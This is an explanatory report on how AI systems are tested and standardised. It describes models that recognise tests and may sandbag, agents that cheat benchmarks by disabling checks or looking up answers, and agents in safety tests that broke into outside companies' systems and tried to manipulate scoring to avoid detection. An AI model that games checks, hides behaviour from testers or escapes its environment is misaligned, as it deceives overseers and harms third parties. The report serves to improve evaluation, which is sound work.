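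Testing rules meant to save money can distort results. With the standard harness and medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6 percent and the run cost about $48,000. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 percent, and the run cost about $26,000 because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. A rule that fixed the effort at medium to save money would have produced a worse measurement at nearly twice the cost.

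Other parts of testing change more slowly. Precision, recall and the Wilson interval have been in use for decades. A rule requiring testers to name the harness and report uncertainty would have applied equally well to ARC-AGI-3 in March and in November.

### When the model recognises the test

Testers can also follow a current procedure correctly and still get a misleading result if the model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

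Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. It gave the model reason to believe that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored at least 99.6 percent on these tasks, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of the samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The figure for the comparison samples was 0 percent, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

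The result is reassuring about what GPT-5.5 did in the test, but less reassuring about what it would do if it did not suspect it was being tested. Other models may already be sandbagging. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report cites evidence that models are beginning to underperform in safety tests.

Suppose a tester runs an agent 1,000 times and sees 20 unsafe actions, a rate of 2 percent. If the agent recognised the test in 520 runs and acted safely in all of them, all 20 unsafe actions came from the 480 runs in which it suspected nothing. The rate for those runs is 4.2 percent, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

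Apollo needed *reasoning traces*, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning, to find signs that a model recognised a test. OpenAI has given these traces to Apollo and to METR, another testing organisation, since GPT-5. A firm that tests a hospital's chatbot through an ordinary interface may never see them. Even the traces are incomplete evidence, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

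### When the agent cheats

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search for cheating in the records of agent tests that CAISI had already run. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In one form, *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that gives away the answer. In another, *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

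| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks on their code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws), internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

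These rates are minimums, and they are shares of all runs, so cheating can account for a much larger share of the successes. If an agent on the last benchmark appeared to succeed in 24 percent of its runs, a cheating rate of 4.8 percent would mean that one in five of those successes came from cheating.

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much cheating can change a test's main result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook.

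Britain's AI Security Institute also looked for cheating, in hacking tasks with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. This finding covers all attempts, while the CAISI rates count only successful ones.

Hamin and Edelman suggest that testers review transcripts, close loopholes, put clear rules in the prompts, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may do, for example whether they may use the internet. NIST warns that spot checks of transcripts may miss rare cheating. If 0.3 percent of runs involve cheating, a random sample of 50 transcripts has a 14 percent chance of containing a case. A reviewer would need about 1,000 transcripts for a 95 percent chance.

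NIST therefore encourages testers to search transcripts with AI tools. These tools can make mistakes too, as the LLM judges in the joint exercises did, so people still need to check a sample of the transcripts they pass as well as the ones they flag. A standard can require this review, but it can't list every shortcut an agent might take, because agents are likely to find new ones as they get better at solving problems.

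### When the test environment is not sealed

In 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, according to Axios' *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*. They found answers to the test and tried to manipulate the scoring system to avoid detection. The test therefore harmed an outside company and failed as a measurement. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the incident, including an agent that had taken part in the attack and so may not have been a reliable source.

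Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered real companies' systems during tests that year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* traces the company's own cases to a misconfiguration in which the test systems were connected to the internet, although testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Wrongly assuming that everything is a test can be more dangerous than the measurement problem that arises when models correctly recognise one.

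Axios reports that the researchers consider it a losing battle to rely only on securing test environments. That is a good reason to add other protections, such as monitoring agents during the run, but not to neglect the security of the environment. Before each test, a tester could use a harmless probe to confirm that nothing inside the environment can reach an outside system, and name a person with the power to stop the run. A standard could require both steps without describing any particular attack.

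Sealing a test environment can, however, make a task unsolvable, as happened with one of the government institutes' hacking puzzles. It may also make the environment look more artificial, which could make the test easier to recognise. Testers will have to weigh realism against safety case by case, which is hard to reduce to a rule.

Existing guidance offers limited help with configuring test environments for agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names this as one of the extra problems that agents raise, but refers readers to other documents for the details, including NIST AI 800-2 and a METR protocol.

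### What experts agree on

An initiative called Evals-Consensus tried to find out which practices are ready to codify. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. This gives senior or outspoken participants less influence than they would have in a meeting. AI Evaluation Digest reported in February 2026 that the organisers had registered their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the answers.

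The organisers started with a systematic review. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the reviewers collected 730 items from 52 studies, with two people working on each step. They acknowledge that the review relied on subjective judgement and may favour highly cited work over newer or less common views.

Academics, AI laboratories, auditors and public institutes took part in two rounds and agreed on 27 practices. The resulting guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement of support. Participants disagreed on other proposals, including outside checks of whether an evaluation is ready for use.

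Agreement among such different groups is good evidence that a rule would meet little resistance, but weaker evidence that it would improve testing. The organisers asked for volunteers, so the participants were probably more interested in careful evaluation than most testers are. Documentation is also easy to support. An outside readiness check would take up test makers' time and give somebody else influence over their work, so some of the opposition may reflect self-interest as well as doubts about the check's value. Such a check might have caught the broken hacking puzzles.

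The review behind the study and the Network's guidance both left out the testing of agents, and the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers only text. The consensus is therefore weakest on agent testing, where cheating and escape matter most, and strongest on the testing that is easiest to standardise. UK AISI acknowledges that the field has not yet settled on best practice for evaluating whole AI systems.

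### Rules for the process and documents that expire

One popular remedy is to standardise how testers work but not the test items they use. For example, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to interpret a result, use it in a decision, judge its quality and, where feasible, repeat the work.

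This would have handled ARC-AGI-3 well. Both of Astra's scores in September were correct, and a reader who knows which harness produced each one can use either. But a process standard can also become outdated. OpenAI recalls that many evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, sending a question and judging the answer. A process standard from that period might not have mentioned harnesses, budgets or tools. Based on CAISI's experiments on attacks that hide instructions in an agent's data, NIST recommends continuously improving shared evaluation frameworks and adapting tests to new systems. A process standard therefore needs revision too, though less often than a set of questions.

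Short-lived documents would be easier to revise, but somebody would still have to revise them. NIST AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft in late November, eight months after comments closed. An expiry date forces a decision, which may be to do nothing. Virginia's face recognition rules lapsed on schedule, while the NIST test they relied on continued.

Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare results over time. METR handled this well when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software. It numbered the new version, reported the changes and retested models under the new conditions. A standard could require the same whenever testers change a method. Without such a rule, a buyer might think a model is better when it was only given an easier test.

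### Yearly accreditation and fresh questions

Singapore's accreditation must be renewed every 12 months, a much shorter cycle than the ISO process, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in about half that time. Annual renewal is probably frequent enough for checking a firm's staff, finances and statistical skills, but it is too slow when the kind of system the firm tests changes suddenly. The AI Verify Foundation could add a reassessment whenever a firm moves from testing chatbots to testing agents, and give applicants a new batch of transcripts with known cases of cheating to find. Otherwise a firm could renew its accreditation every year based on increasingly outdated work.

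Replacing hidden test sets with new secret questions makes it harder for developers to prepare for a test, especially if the tester draws the topics at random. A developer with time to prepare for five topics out of 20 can cover the whole test if it knows which five will come up, but only a quarter of it on average if the tester draws five at random. AI Evaluation Digest describes a game-theory paper that recommends random, private benchmarks to push developers towards broad improvement.

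But models can still saturate a test that is kept secret. ARC Prize measured Astra's score of 99.9 percent on a set of games it calls "semi-private". Once models can do almost everything in a hidden test, the tester needs harder questions, because new ones of the same difficulty will not help.

When a test is updated with harder questions, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the tester also runs an older model on the new questions. Suppose an older model scored 70 percent last year and scores 60 percent on this year's questions. A newer model that scores 75 percent this year is 15 points ahead on the same questions, although comparing it with last year's score would show a gap of only five. An online proposal, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, would help provide such comparisons. Companies would agree on how to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report with results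 for current and retired models. They could also give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many models and share only the results.

Replacing tests regularly could be expensive. A single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 across settings from medium to maximum. Writing the questions also takes work. Agents' Last Exam, a newer benchmark, has 1,490 tasks from experts. A well-funded government testbed could afford regular replacements more easily than a small testing firm, which is another argument for public funding.

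### What the developers want

OpenAI published its playbook on May 29, 2026, partly to influence national and international standards. It mainly argues that a test report should state exactly what the test was meant to show, because different claims need different set-ups.

| Claim | Set-up that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use |
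| One system is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or standardised harnesses |
| Safeguards can withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question |

OpenAI wants standards to require details of the tasks, the system and its safeguards, the budget, and the methods used to draw out the system's abilities. Testers should also explain how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and broken tasks. These requirements are sensible, and the evidence for reporting the budget is persuasive. When UK AISI raised an agent's budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. A test report should present the score as what the system achieved with that budget, not as the limit of its abilities.

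OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, a success costs $400 on average. That may be cheap for a determined attacker, even though a 5 percent success rate could look harmless on its own.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how models are tested. It asks evaluators to test its models with at least a baseline in Codex, its own agent software, and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing companies' coding agents. Codex is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but it may still suit OpenAI's models best. Better elicitation also gives OpenAI higher scores, which it can advertise. But ARC Prize's results support the point about harnesses, and a higher score on a dangerous skill could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. Standards bodies should adopt the reporting rules and leave the choice of shared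 harness to someone who does not sell models.

OpenAI would make the disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", a phrase that a company could use to withhold almost anything. As with accredited testers, it would help if the company listed what it withheld.

OpenAI takes part in SC 42 and NIST's consortium, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI could therefore influence both the standards for its products and the criteria for checking them. Its advice may still be sound, but public institutes and independent testers need enough time and money to take part on similar terms.

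The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, set out its members' views in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Outside assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or supply skills the developer lacks. The Forum accepts that the shortage of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It wants best practice to advance alongside longer-term standards, which is reasonable given how long standards take to develop.

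The Forum is more cautious about access. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and it presents outside assessment as something developers arrange where appropriate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by contrast, calls for audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", covering companies' safety and security practices as well as their systems.

The two positions may be closer than they sound, because even the minimum access needed for a serious test can be extensive. An assessor may need a model's reasoning traces to find out whether it recognised a test. Repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. The main disagreement is over who decides what access is necessary. If the developer decides, it can withhold a record that would undermine its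 claim. A standard that set a minimum level of access for each kind of claim would be more useful than general advice to give more or less access.

### How to tell whether a standard works

The number of documents a standards body publishes does not show whether they have improved testing. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) suggests starting an evaluation with a *theory of change*, an explicit account of how a standard is supposed to achieve its goals. Experts' time is an input, drafting an activity, and the published standard an output. Adoption is the main outcome, and the goals include trustworthy systems and faster innovation.

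The hard part is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the standard. Suppose serious errors per 1,000 chatbot conversations fall from eight to five at hospitals that adopt a testing standard. If errors at other hospitals fall from 12 to ten in the same year because the underlying models have improved, the standard cannot take credit for the whole reduction. A common estimate of its effect is the *difference in differences*:

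(8 − 5) − (12 − 10) = 1

This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard. Hospitals that volunteer for a standard may be more careful in other ways, which would make the standard look better than it is. The standard could also look worse than it is, because better testing may reveal errors that staff used to miss.

Lane acknowledges that nobody has applied this approach to standards before. An evaluation may be impossible if there are too few cases or too many other influences. It may also take too long. In agricultural research, a return on investment most commonly took 11 to 20 years. Lane thinks the pace of AI could shorten the wait, but a testing standard might still be obsolete before anyone could measure its final effects. The report is less neutral when it asserts that standards developed with the people who will use them "inevitably increase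 innovation and greater trust", a claim that an evaluation is supposed to test.

Adoption is easier to measure. Lane suggests looking at purchases, downloads, citations and surveys, and checking whether published material follows a standard's advice. Researchers could already do this for testing guidance by taking 100 public test reports from before the Network's guidance and 100 from after it, and counting how many in each group give the model version, the settings and the uncertainty. An increase would not prove that the guidance caused the change, but no increase would suggest that the guidance was not being widely adopted.

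A randomised trial could provide stronger evidence within months. NIST or Singapore's AI safety institute could recruit 20 testing firms and give them all the same agent, with known faults planted in it. Ten firms chosen at random would follow the standard, and the other ten would use their own methods. If the standard works, the firms following it should find more of the faults and agree more closely with one another. With only 20 firms, the trial could detect only a large difference, but a standard that makes little difference may not be worth the cost of compliance. The organisers could repeat the trial each year with a newer agent, and if the advantage disappeared, the standards committee would know that the standard needed revision.
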